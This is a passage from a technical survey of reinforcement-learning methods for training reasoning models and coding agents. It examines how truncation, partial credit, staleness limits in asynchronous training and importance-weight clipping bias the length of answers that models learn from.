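With mathematics problems, the worry is that a cut-off answer would have been right. DeepSWE is more concerned with undeserved success. An agent changes files as it works, so a program can test those files even if the agent never submits them. The agent might fix the fault within ten steps without realising it, then edit unrelated files until time runs out. Rewarding that attempt would reinforce the aimless edits along with the fix. With compact filtering, only submitted attempts can earn a reward, which also encourages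 the agent to test its work before submitting.

In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, compact filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward, compared with a run without filtering. The developers could also have removed the undeserved rewards by scoring every unsubmitted attempt as zero, which would have preserved the incentive to finish, but they don't report testing this.

Masking has a further justification for timeouts, because an attempt can time out for reasons the agent doesn't control, such as the slow servers and failed summaries in T1. Penalising these attempts could discourage behaviour that didn't cause the timeout, so it is better to ignore them. This argument is weaker for step limits, which an agent usually reaches through its own choices.

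The developers also say compact filtering led the model to think less within each step and take more steps per attempt. In one run that used it, the average response became shorter while the number of steps rose. There was no matching run without the filter, so other parts of the training could equally explain the shift.

### Partial credit for answers finished before the cut

Another approach is to change the task so that a cut doesn't erase everything. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, put three problems into one prompt and have the model solve them in order, with a single cap of 8,000 tokens for all three. Each answer that the model completes before the cut keeps its credit. For rollout $j$, the accuracy part of the reward is

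$$r_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_{i,j}$$

where $N$ is 3, and $X_{i,j}$ is 1 if the rollout contains a complete, correct answer to problem $i$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by all three problems, including unfinished ones, means that the model gains nothing by skipping hard ones.

Suppose the cap cuts off all four rollouts in a group, after zero, one, two and one correct answers. Their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which average 1/3, so their advantages before scaling are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0. If each rollout had held only one problem and none had finished its answer, all four advantages would have been zero. The method also gives zero advantages if the model can't finish even the first problem. Masking whole cut-off rollouts would remove the credit for finished answers that the method is meant to preserve.

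Sharing a cap also puts a price on long reasoning that depends on what it displaces. Extra thought that raises the chance of solving one problem by $\Delta p$ is worthwhile only if

$$\Delta p>\sum_{k\in D}p_k$$

where $D$ is the set of later problems that the model no longer has room to finish, and $p_k$ is its chance of solving each one. A check that adds 20 percentage points is worthwhile if it displaces nothing, but not if it crowds out a problem that the model would solve half the time. DAPO's penalty charges for tokens in the last part of the allowance whether or not they displace anything.

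Compared with training on single problems with a 32,000-token cap, the method used 82% fewer tokens per update on a 4-billion-parameter model and 79% fewer on an 8-billion-parameter one. With one problem per prompt, average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 75.3% to 77.7% for the smaller model and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the larger one. Answers became about a quarter shorter.

These accuracy figures compare each model with itself before training, and Yang, Ma and colleagues give no accuracy for the models trained with the 32,000-token cap. The reported savings are therefore per update, and it is unknown how much the method saves in reaching a given accuracy. Models trained this way might also learn less from problems that need more than 8,000 tokens, since no rollout can solve them within the shared cap.

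### Trimming only what the model already solves

*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a side effect of reinforcement learning, answers grew longer even on problems where every answer in the GRPO group was right. The model learns nothing from such a group. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often open a new stretch of reasoning, became more common on both hard and easy problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to deliberate on hard problems and then does the same on easy ones.

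DAPO's penalty can't correct this, because DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right. Wu and colleagues use only those groups. Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, lets the answers finish and then trims any that are unusually long for the group. The cutoff is

$$T=\lfloor\mu_L+\alpha\,\sigma_L\rfloor$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's answer lengths, and $\alpha$ is 3. The method leaves an answer alone if trimming would remove fewer than 32 tokens. It then scores the trimmed text again. If the final result was in the part removed, the answer now counts as wrong. In a group of 32, one such answer gets an advantage of about −5.6, and each of the others gets about +0.18.

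The rule needs large groups. In a group of ten or fewer, no answer can be more than three standard deviations above the mean length, so the method would never trim anything at the common group size of eight. Wu and colleagues used groups of 32, and even then the method trimmed fewer than 0.5% of answers.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary cap of 8,000 tokens improved from 30.0% to 52.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, and its average answer shrank from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. Most of this came from the rest of the training method, since the model reached 51.5% with an average of 6,879 tokens without trimming. Trimming therefore made answers about 25% shorter with no clear change in accuracy.

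Too much trimming does harm, however. When Wu and colleagues applied it to every group instead of only the fully solved ones, accuracy fell to 47.8%. With a cutoff of one or two standard deviations, training collapsed. Even the normal version made the model's use of reasoning words much less varied, so they added a penalty on abrupt changes. Without that penalty, accuracy was 47.9%.

The method trims only answers to problems the model solves every time, yet the 25% reduction appeared on competition problems, about half of which the model still got wrong. Brevity seems to have carried over from easy problems to hard ones, just as deliberation carried over from hard problems to easy ones. Accuracy didn't suffer in this case.

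The trimming rule also can't protect hard problems from the ordinary cap. When Wu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a cap of 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 72.4% to 65.3%, even though the test allowed 32,768 tokens. With a training cap of 8,000, accuracy rose slightly from 72.4% to 73.2%.

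## Why are long answers the most out of date, and do age limits remove them?

Most asynchronous systems limit staleness, because training on very old answers can slow learning or make it collapse. Engineers set this limit in updates, regardless of length, but it can still work as a length cap because a long answer becomes staler while the model is writing it.

### From updates to tokens

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the trainer makes one update a minute. The model then writes 3,000 tokens between updates, so a 60,000-token answer spans twenty updates. A rule that rejects any answer started more than eight updates ago would remove every answer longer than 24,000 tokens, even if none waited in the buffer.

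Li and colleagues separate the staleness an answer gains while it is being written from the staleness it gains while waiting. Both count towards the limit of eight updates, so each update that passes while an answer waits in the buffer reduces the permitted length by 3,000 tokens. The extra update of staleness that *KnitTrans* measured with separate processors would lower the maximum from 24,000 tokens to 21,000. With GRPO, finished answers also wait for the slowest one in their group, so a single 60,000-token answer can make seven short ones too old.

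A limit on the average age of an answer's tokens is looser than the same limit on its oldest token, as the earlier toy example showed. If newer versions of the model take over during a 60,000-token answer, its tokens are about ten updates old on average when it ends. An average-age limit of eight updates would therefore allow answers of up to about 48,000 tokens.

Faster training hardware can unintentionally lower the limit on answer length. If the trainer made two updates a minute instead of one and the model still wrote at the same speed, the limit would fall from 24,000 tokens to 12,000. An agent's answer also becomes more out of date while the agent waits for tools. At one update a minute, a five-minute test suite would use up five of the eight permitted updates before the agent wrote anything further.

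How long an answer is compared with the others in the run matters more than its length in tokens. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derived formulas for average staleness. When the trainer is waiting for data, their reasoning implies that an answer of length $L$ spans about

$$\frac{C}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\bar L}$$

updates, where $C$ is the number of rollouts in progress, $B$ the number in a batch, and $\bar L$ the average length. If every answer doubled in length, batches would take twice as long to fill and updates would come half as often, so staleness would stay the same.

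Dong and colleagues checked this with four sets of 64 prompts. Mean staleness was higher when answer lengths varied more within a group, but not when answers were longer on average. In the two sets averaging about 7,000 tokens, it was 1.98 when lengths varied little and 2.37 when they varied more. In the two sets averaging about 11,000 tokens, it was 1.85 and 2.22.

A limit of eight updates therefore removes answers longer than $8B/C$ times the average. The first example corresponds to $C=B$ and an average of 3,000 tokens. In a synchronous run that Hu and colleagues analysed, answers averaged 3,536 tokens after 100 steps, and the longest had 30,720. With $C=B$, a limit of eight would remove only answers longer than about 28,000 tokens. With twice as many rollouts in progress, it would remove those longer than about 14,000.

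How strict an age limit is therefore depends on how many tokens the model can write between updates, as well as on the permitted age. *Intern-S2-Preview* sets a limit of three updates for a model whose answers can reach 65,536 tokens. The longest answers survive only if the model can write about 22,000 tokens between updates, which takes about seven minutes at 50 tokens a second. Each batch contains 8,192 answers, so updates may well be that far apart. At the same writing speed, a system that updated every minute would remove every answer above 9,000 tokens under the same limit.

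### What the trainer no longer sees

Dong and colleagues simulated two ways of controlling staleness. One rejects every rollout above a maximum age. The other ignores age and, when the buffer is full, drops the group that finished longest ago. The table shows a simulation in which answer lengths varied widely and the longest answer had 12,080 tokens.

| Rule | Average length written | Average length used | Longest answer used |
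|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum age of 1 update | 1,354 | 897 | 5,430 |
| Maximum age of 2 updates | 1,359 | 962 | 6,388 |
| Maximum age of 4 updates | 1,351 | 1,077 | 9,572 |
| Drop the earliest finished when full | 1,349 | 1,344 | 12,080 |

The strictest age limit made the average answer used for training 34% shorter than the average answer the model wrote. Even a limit of four updates made it 20% shorter. These figures are for a system that has settled, so the skew is permanent, unlike the start-up skew described earlier.

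When answer lengths were less spread out, a limit of four updates removed none of the very longest answers, but the average length still fell by about 4%. Long answers use up most of the four updates allowed while they are being written, so a short wait afterwards can push them over the limit. An age limit therefore removes some long answers well before it is strict enough to remove them all.

Dropping the group that finished earliest avoids nearly all of this bias, because whether a group is kept depends on how many others finish after it and hardly at all on how long it took to write. But the rule limits only the time finished groups spend waiting. A 60,000-token answer in the first example would still reach the trainer twenty updates after generation began. Dong and colleagues recommend a buffer that holds one batch, which keeps waiting short without selecting by length.

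Rejecting an old answer removes it from the training data, whereas scoring a cut-off answer zero directly teaches the model to be brief. However, if the system rejects every long answer in the earlier 50%/70% example, the trainer has no long answers to compare with the short ones, so the model can't learn from that prompt that the long approach works better.

Older answers are also longer in real training logs. Hu and colleagues analysed 365,120 answers to mathematics problems from their system, DORA, and from runs with partial rollouts and synchronous training. Under DORA, answers that were one version old had a median of 1,495 tokens, 47% more than the 1,015 for fresh answers. They were also correct slightly less often (55.6% against 58.9%).

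Hu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to harder problems, because the gap disappears when they compare problems of similar difficulty. But they define difficulty by how often these same answers were right. Groups of similar difficulty will therefore have similar accuracy whether or not age made the answers worse, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of age. The fixed-model test by Li and colleagues, described earlier, is more convincing, because age couldn't affect the quality of those answers.

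An age limit may therefore remove useful training data, although the effect appears small in the DORA logs. GRPO learns most from problems that the model solves about half the time, because their rewards vary most. In the logs, answers to these problems were roughly a quarter to a third longer than answers to the easiest problems, but their average staleness was only about 1.0, compared with 0.87 for the easiest. The difference could be larger in systems where long answers span many model versions.

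### Ranking by drift instead of age

Age is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is out of date, because several updates may barely change the probabilities of its text. Li and colleagues apply this idea in PACE, a method in which the number of finished rollouts to reject is set separately from the choice of which ones to reject.

The number depends on how full the buffer is. If the buffer holds $N$ finished rollouts and the target is $N^{\text{tar}}$, PACE aims to reject a fraction

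$$r=\frac{N-N^{\text{tar}}}{N}$$

when $N$ is above the target, and none otherwise. With 500 rollouts in the buffer and a target of 400, it would aim to reject 20%. PACE smooths this fraction over time. When the trainer can't keep up, a backlog adds to waiting time without making training any faster, so removing it keeps the data fresher at little cost.

To choose which rollouts to reject, PACE measures how much the model has changed its view of text it has already written. When new weights interrupt a rollout, the system calculates the new model's probability for each token so far and compares it with the recorded one. For a prefix of $m$ tokens, the Prefix Forgetting Score is

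$$s_{\text{pre}}=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big|\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)\big|$$

where both probabilities take the preceding text into account. A low score means that the new model would have been about as likely to write the same words. The system then ranks the score against recent ones and converts it into a weight $F$ between 0 and 1. The rollout's effective staleness is

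$$K_{\text{eff}}=K_{\text{wait}}+F\,K_{\text{gen}}$$

where $K_{\text{wait}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the staleness gained while waiting and while writing. PACE rejects rollouts with the highest values first.

Suppose a long answer gained eight updates of staleness while the model was writing it and none in the buffer. With the main settings, if its drift is higher than only a quarter of recent scores, $F$ is about 0.01 and the answer counts as 0.1 updates old. If its drift is higher than three quarters of them, it counts as 7.9 updates old. A short answer that spent two updates in the buffer counts as at least 2 updates old, so PACE would reject it before the low-drift long answer but after the high-drift one.

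Li and colleagues tested PACE on mathematics, first with an 8-billion-parameter model using plain reasoning and then with a 4-billion-parameter model that could run code. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks at each run's best evaluation within 300 updates.

| Method | Plain reasoning | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
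| Reject by age alone | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Reject by drift-weighted writing staleness alone | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

At equal running time, PACE's average accuracy on plain reasoning was 18.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of unfiltered asynchronous training. At each run's best evaluation, the difference was 5 percentage points. PACE also matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. In a separate timing test, an update took 28.2 seconds with PACE, 26.2 without a filter and 97.0 in synchronous training.

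Rejecting by age alone still beat having no filter in both tests, so in these runs the benefit of clearing the backlog outweighed any harm from losing harder problems. Adding the drift score gained another 2.1 points in each test. That is consistent with the concern that age limits discard harder problems, but Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance could explain some of the gain.

PACE reduced waiting staleness in the training data, but the staleness gained during writing did not fall comparably. This suggests that PACE kept many of the slow answers, as intended. Li and colleagues don't report whether the trained models reason for longer. Answers could have at most 8,192 tokens, and in the plain reasoning runs a length penalty applied to the last 4,096 of them. In those runs, PACE also scored at most 1,024 tokens per answer, so its scores may be unreliable for a 60,000-token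 answer.

### Masking the old part of an answer

A system can ignore only the tokens that are too old, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole answer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes such a rule for partial rollouts. A token is fresh if its staleness is within a set maximum. If fresh tokens make up a large enough share of the answer, the trainer uses them and masks the stale tokens at the beginning of the answer. Otherwise it drops the whole answer.

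In the first example, with a maximum staleness of eight and no waiting, only the last 24,000 tokens of an answer longer than that are fresh. If at least half the tokens must be fresh, the rule accepts answers of up to 48,000 tokens. It would drop the 60,000-token answer because only 40% of it is fresh. If the required share were 40%, it would keep that answer but mask the first 36,000 tokens.

The masked part usually includes the tokens in which the model interprets the problem and chooses an approach. Training can still reinforce how the model carries out its plan and checks the result, but it can't directly reinforce the tokens that formed the plan. If the model chooses to reason at length in the masked part, a successful long answer doesn't directly make that choice more likely.

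GRPO can make the problem worse. If all the answers to a prompt start together, their opening tokens are equally old when the slowest answer finishes, so if the long answer's opening is stale, the short answers' openings are too. A 3,000-token answer in the same group will have finished 19 updates earlier, and all its tokens will be stale. The model then learns nothing from that group about which approach to choose at the start.

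A system that trains on each answer separately, with a critic to predict the baseline, could keep part of this signal. In the 50%/70% example, the short answers would reach the trainer while fresh. Their average advantage would be −0.10, so they would still push the model towards the long approach, but with half the usual strength because the openings of the long answers would be masked. If only one answer in ten took the long approach, a tenth of the usual push would remain.

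DeepSeek's developers also mask tokens that are too stale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that they also control when new rollouts start and how long the trainer waits, which limits how much of the training data comes from older versions of the model. When new weights arrive during an answer, Solar's system recomputes the model's stored intermediate results for the existing text, while DeepSeek's reuses the old ones to save computation. Neither report compares training with and without the mask, so its effect on reasoning length is unknown.

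### Finishing with the version that started

DORA runs several versions of the model at once so that the version that started an answer can finish it. Most new answers start with the latest version. As the old versions have fewer answers left to finish, DORA groups those answers on fewer processors and frees the rest. It can transfer the stored intermediate results unchanged because the weights used for each answer stay the same.

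This keeps every token in the training data, but the whole answer is as old as its first token. DORA limits this age by moving its window of permitted versions forward only once every answer from the oldest version has reached the trainer. A very long answer can therefore delay training instead of being rejected.

*LoongSage* offers a similar rule that ties the start of new work to the oldest unfinished group. In the first example, with a staleness limit of eight updates, the trainer would run out of data after about nine minutes and wait about eleven more for the 60,000-token answer. Capping only the total number of outstanding rollouts wouldn't have this effect, because other rollouts could keep starting and finishing while the long one grew older.

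Hu and colleagues argue that using one version of the model for a whole answer also avoids an error in the learning signal, which they call advantage-substitution bias. When a newer version finishes an answer, the final reward depends on how well that version continued, so it no longer measures how well the version that wrote the opening would have finished. However, they acknowledge that switching versions keeps the later tokens closer to the current model, so neither approach is better in every respect.

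Their experiments don't show clear harm from mixing model versions. In the logs they analysed, DORA, partial rollouts and synchronous training all reached pass rates between 57% and 60%. In a separate 100-step comparison, DORA's training reward closely followed that of synchronous training, though learning was somewhat slower with a staleness limit of three than with a limit of one. Each version in these experiments covered 16 smaller updates, so a limit of three allowed more change in the model than it would have if each version were a single update.

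*Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets no age limit and lets each group of processors fetch the latest weights whenever it finishes its current work. Every answer still comes from a single version of the weights, and its age on completion depends only on how long it took to write and how fast the trainer was updating the weights. The system also gathers leftover long answers onto fewer processors so that the others can move to newer weights. This barely delays the long answers, because writing 64 answers at once takes about as long per token as writing eight. In one test, gathering them raised the rate of writing by 26%.

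In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, answers were typically less than three versions old when finished, and never more than four. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training reward rose 1.77 times as fast as with the best alternative, and for a 32-billion-parameter model, 1.59 times as fast. Sheng and colleagues attribute slower learning in AReaL, the system by Fu and colleagues, partly to its mixed-version answers. But AReaL also used different software and a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing versions.

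Staleness was low partly because of the workload, not only the design. Each batch contained 8,192 answers of at most 16,000 tokens, so new model versions came slowly compared with the time needed to write an answer. If answers took hours and updates took minutes, the same system would produce much older data. It would still accept the long answers, but they would have the largest mismatch between the model that wrote them and the model being updated.

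## Does importance weighting treat long and short answers alike?

A trainer that keeps an old answer can correct for its age by weighting it. The exact weight is the importance ratio, but for a long answer this ratio is often close to zero and occasionally enormous, so almost every system limits or replaces it. These limits can affect long and short answers very differently, even when length is not part of the rule.

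### Why the exact weight is a product over tokens

Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy, which wrote the answers, and $\pi$ the learner policy. The trainer needs an average over answers from $\pi$ but has only answers from $\mu$. If $f(y)$ is the quantity to average, weighting solves the problem, as Li and Liu (2025) show in a short derivation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[W(y)\,f(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(y)\big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad W(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

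On the left, each answer counts in proportion to $\mu(y)\,W(y)$. The $\mu(y)$ cancels, leaving $\pi(y)$, which is how often the new model would write that answer.

In training, $f(y)$ is $(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)$, so the result is the policy gradient. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write an answer, each copy of that answer counts twice. Setting $f(y)=1$ shows that the weights average exactly 1.

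As before, weighting can't bring back answers that a length cap or an age limit has removed.

Each model's probability for an answer is a product over its tokens, so the weight is a product too:

$$W(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Tiny differences at each token compound over a long answer. If every token's ratio were 0.9998, a 1,000-token answer would have a weight $W$ of 0.82 and a 16,000-token answer a weight of 0.04. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *VESPO* that this makes training unstable because $W$ multiplies the sum of all the token gradients, so a difference anywhere in the answer changes the size of every token's update.

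### How a fixed band becomes a length filter

Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02, or about 2% per token. Each ratio must average 1 over the old model's choices. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, their mean is therefore $-\sigma^2/2$, as Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, note. For an answer of $T$ tokens, this gives

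$$\log W\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(-\frac{T\sigma^2}{2},\;T\sigma^2\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(W)=e^{T\sigma^2}-1$$

Now suppose the trainer discards every answer whose weight falls outside the band from 0.5 to 2.

| Answer length | Median weight | Below 0.5 | Within the band | Above 2 | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.82 | 22% | 70% | 8% | 0.49 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.45 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 4.0 |
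| 16,000 tokens | 0.04 | 84% | 10% | 6% | about 600 |

The trainer keeps about 70% of the 1,000-token answers but only 10% of the 16,000-token ones, even though the model has changed by the same small amount at each token. The gap could be even wider in an asynchronous system, because long answers are also older.

Suppose the short approach in the earlier 50%/70% example takes 1,000 tokens and the long one takes 16,000. If the trainer computes the baseline from all answers before discarding any, the push towards the long approach falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The earlier formula still applies because the weights of the kept answers average 1 at both lengths. The push doesn't reverse direction as long as the drift is unrelated to success, but the model learns about the long approach much more slowly.

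Removing the band would restore the correct average but add extreme noise. With a variance of 600, roughly 600 old answers of 16,000 tokens provide as much information as one fresh answer.

### Four ways to weight a token

Algorithms differ in how much of the product they use. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the bias and variance of four forms of the importance weight. The table shows the weight each form gives the last token of an answer in the worked example.

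| Form | Weight on token $t$ | Exact correction? | Variance, 1,000 tokens | Variance, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token (GRPO) | $\rho_t$ | No | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Full-sequence | $\prod_{i=1}^{T}\rho_i$ | Yes | 0.49 | about 600 |
| Length-normalised (GSPO) | $\big(\prod_{i=1}^{T}\rho_i\big)^{1/T}$ | No | 0.0000004 | 0.00000003 |
| Cumulative (CTPO) | $\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i$ | Yes, given exact token advantages | 0.49 | about 600 |

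GRPO's per-token ratio corrects for the change in the current token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of the tokens before it. Suppose the old model wrote an answer with an opening that the new model would almost never produce, but given that opening, both models assign the same probability to each later token. Those later tokens then have a ratio of 1 and get full-strength updates, even though the new model would rarely reach them.

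Li and Liu show that the bias from per-token weighting can grow with the square of the number of tokens. They consider it tolerable when a few controlled updates are the only source of mismatch. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how far per-token weighting could misjudge an update's effect on average reward. For 4,096-token answers and a very small divergence at each token, the classical bound allows an error of up to 1,677, even though the reward can't exceed 1. Their own best bound for a similar case is 4.1. Both figures are worst cases, and actual errors may be far smaller.

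Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole answer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the weight should apply to the whole answer because the reward does. For an answer of $T$ tokens, GSPO controls the variance by taking the $T$-th root of the full ratio, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. The resulting weight is very stable but is no longer the exact correction.

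Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, multiplies the ratios only up to the current token. The later ratios average 1 whatever came before, so including them adds noise without correcting anything. At token 1,000 of a 16,000-token answer, the variance is 0.49 with the cumulative weight and about 600 with the full-answer weight. The two weights are equal at the last token.

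The proof that CTPO is unbiased assumes that training uses each token's advantage under the new model. In practice, CTPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage based on the final reward, as GRPO does. That reward reflects how well the old model finished the answer, so some bias remains. Hu and colleagues described a related error in partial rollouts, where a newer version of the model finishes an answer that an older version began.

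A fixed band on the cumulative ratio would also filter tokens by position. In the example, 70% of the ratios at token 1,000 would fall between 0.5 and 2, but only 10% of those at token 16,000 would. The model would learn from the beginnings of long answers but rarely from their endings. Solar's rule for masking old tokens has the opposite effect. CTPO therefore widens its band in proportion to $\sqrt t$. CTPO scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO in tests on mathematics with a Python tool and answers of up to 8,000 tokens, using models of 4 and 14 billion parameters.

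Two other methods approximate the cumulative ratio to reduce its variance. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) reports that the cumulative ratio's extreme values tend to come near the end of an answer. Its method multiplies the current token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens. In the example, this smallest ratio is typically about 0.94 after 1,000 tokens and 0.92 after 16,000, so it depends very little on length.

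Cai and colleagues split the exact weight into a correction for reaching the current point and a correction for choosing the next token. They then take the geometric mean of all the ratios so far, and narrow the band roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ because this mean varies less as the answer grows. They report relative gains in average accuracy over GRPO of up to 48% on mathematics and 12% on code. But a geometric mean is nearly always close to 1, so their method, like GSPO, corrects much less than the exact weight would.

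### Limiting the weights changes the target

A trainer can cap large weights instead of discarding the answers. This reduces the noise but changes what the model learns from, as Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, showed for an asynchronous system that trained agents on games and navigation tasks. Their correction, V-trace, caps each action's ratio at $\bar\rho$. In the simplest setting, the critic's estimates then converge to the values of a different policy:

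$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a\mid s)=\frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a\mid s),\;\pi(a\mid s)\big)}{\sum_b\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b\mid s),\;\pi(b\mid s)\big)}$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, and the sum runs over all possible actions $b$. With no cap, this is the new policy. As the cap approaches zero, it becomes the old one, and in between it lies somewhere between the two. V-trace also has a second cap, on the ratios that carry information back to earlier steps, which affects how quickly the estimates converge but not where they end up.

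Suppose the old model takes the long approach 10% of the time and the new one 50%. The exact weights are 5 for the long approach and 0.56 for the short one. With a cap of 1, the target policy takes the long approach 17% of the time, and with a cap of 2, 29%. If the old model had taken the long approach 50% of the time and the new one 10%, a cap of 1 would again give 17%, which is now above the new model's rate. Capping therefore pulls the target policy towards the old model's behaviour, whether the old model took the long approach more or less often than the new one.

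Shen and colleagues extend the idea to whole answers. If the trainer replaces $W$ with any function $\phi(W)$, the weighted average is, up to a constant, an average over answers from

$$Q(y)\propto\mu(y)\,\phi(W(y))$$

With a cap of $c$, $Q$ is proportional to $\min(\pi,\,c\mu)$. In the worked example, the exact weights average 1 at every length. A cap of 2 lowers this average to 0.94 for 1,000-token answers and 0.28 for 16,000-token ones. Capping preserves more of the long answers' influence than discarding everything outside the band does, but it still favours short answers.

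### Making the band fair to length

Real training runs show a similar spread. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured the full log-ratio for 217,454 answers. Its standard deviation was roughly $0.030\sqrt L$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, and its distribution was close to normal within two standard deviations.

They also found a mean log ratio near zero, whereas in the worked example it falls steadily with length. (A normal distribution with mean zero would make the average ratio larger than 1, so these descriptions can't all be exact.) With their figures, a band from 0.5 to 2 would keep about 53% of 1,000-token answers and 14% of 16,000-token ones, so it would still discard a larger share of long answers.

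GSPO's band has the opposite effect. The geometric mean varies less in longer answers, so a larger share of them falls within the band. Shen and colleagues list the standard limits as roughly 0.9997 and 1.0004. In the worked example, these limits would keep 39% of 1,000-token answers and 74% of 16,000-token ones.

Mao and colleagues propose Fair Sequence Policy Optimization (FSPO), which widens the band with the square root of length:

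$$|\log W|\le c\sqrt L$$

With $c=0.03$, a 10,000-token answer can have a weight of up to about 20. The fixed band used for comparison had an upper limit of 1.67. Raising that limit to 20 for every answer didn't help, which suggests that the scaling with length mattered, not just the wider band.

The square-root rule treats short and long answers alike only if the mean log-ratio stays near zero. In the worked example, a band that runs from 0.5 to 2 at 1,000 tokens and from 1/16 to 16 at 16,000 tokens would keep 70% of the short answers but only 42% of the long ones. This is because the mean log-ratio falls in proportion to length, while the band widens on a log scale only with the square root of length. Centring the band on the mean at each length would keep 73% of both. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that other training setups may need such an adjustment.

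They measure unfairness with a length reweighting error:

$$\mathrm{LRE}=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{q(L)}{\bar q}-1\right|\right]$$

where $q(L)$ is the share of answers of length $L$ that the band keeps and $\bar q$ is the average share. An equal mix of the 1,000- and 16,000-token answers in the example would give an error of 0.38. In their runs it was 0.16 with the fixed band, 0.26 with GSPO and 0.04 with FSPO. They prove that a smaller error gives a stronger guarantee that the update points in the right direction, provided that clipping does little damage among answers of the same length.

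With an 8-billion-parameter model, FSPO averaged 49.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.0% to 47.8% for GRPO, GSPO and the fixed band. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it had no such advantage, averaging 29.2% compared with 29.4% for the fixed band.

With the fixed band, answers eventually grew very long and contained much filler, even though the band removed long answers more often. Although GSPO removed short answers more often, answers trained with it were slow to lengthen, especially with the smaller model.

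Mao and colleagues suggest that the fixed band had suppressed the penalties on long wrong answers. The clipping used in PPO and GRPO ignores a right answer only when its ratio is above the band, and a wrong answer only when its ratio is below it. In the worked example, this removes 84% of the wrong 16,000-token answers but only 6% of the right ones. Most of the remaining right answers have tiny weights, so the net effect is hard to predict from these counts. Still, discarding long answers can make a model's answers longer, because it removes penalties as well as rewards.

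### Equal acceptance or equal correction?

Shen and colleagues instead object that length normalisation treats mild and severe drift alike. In the worked example, the median 1,000-token answer and the median 16,000-token answer both have a GSPO weight of 0.9998, but their exact weights are 0.82 and 0.04. This means the new model is 82% as likely as the old one to write the short answer, but only 4% as likely to write the long one.

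The distribution behind GSPO's weights makes the problem explicit:

$$Q_{\text{GSPO}}(y)\propto\mu(y)^{1-1/T}\,\pi(y)^{1/T}$$

GSPO's $1/T$ exponent keeps the reweighted distribution closer to the old policy as the answer length $T$ grows. *ReSPO* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that clipping can't remove the dependence on length, because the exponent has already introduced it. Any answer inside GSPO's clipping band has a weight within 0.04% of 1, so GSPO mostly selects which answers to keep and barely corrects the ones it keeps.

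VESPO, the method by Shen and colleagues, works on the full ratio and replaces the hard limits with a smooth function:

$$\phi(W)=W^{c_1}\,e^{\,c_2(1-W)}$$

The function equals 1 for a fresh answer and falls towards zero when $W$ is very small or very large. VESPO uses $c_1=2$ and $c_2=3$ for answers with a positive advantage, and $c_1=3$ and $c_2=2$ for answers with a negative advantage.

Length doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects the result through $W$. In the worked example, a right answer with the median ratio would have a weight of 1.15 at 1,000 tokens and 0.03 at 16,000. FSPO is designed to accept the same share of answers at every length, and VESPO is designed to treat answers with the same ratio alike, but no single rule can do both when ratios spread out more as answers get longer.

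These experiments did not compare the two methods directly, but VESPO did well against others. Shen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the model's subnetworks. With each batch split into eight updates, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 70.0% with VESPO, 59.1% with GSPO and 57.0% with GRPO. With 64 updates per batch, accuracy fell to 61.8% with VESPO and 47.6% with GSPO. On an 8-billion-parameter model, VESPO only tied with SAPO, which limits token ratios smoothly.

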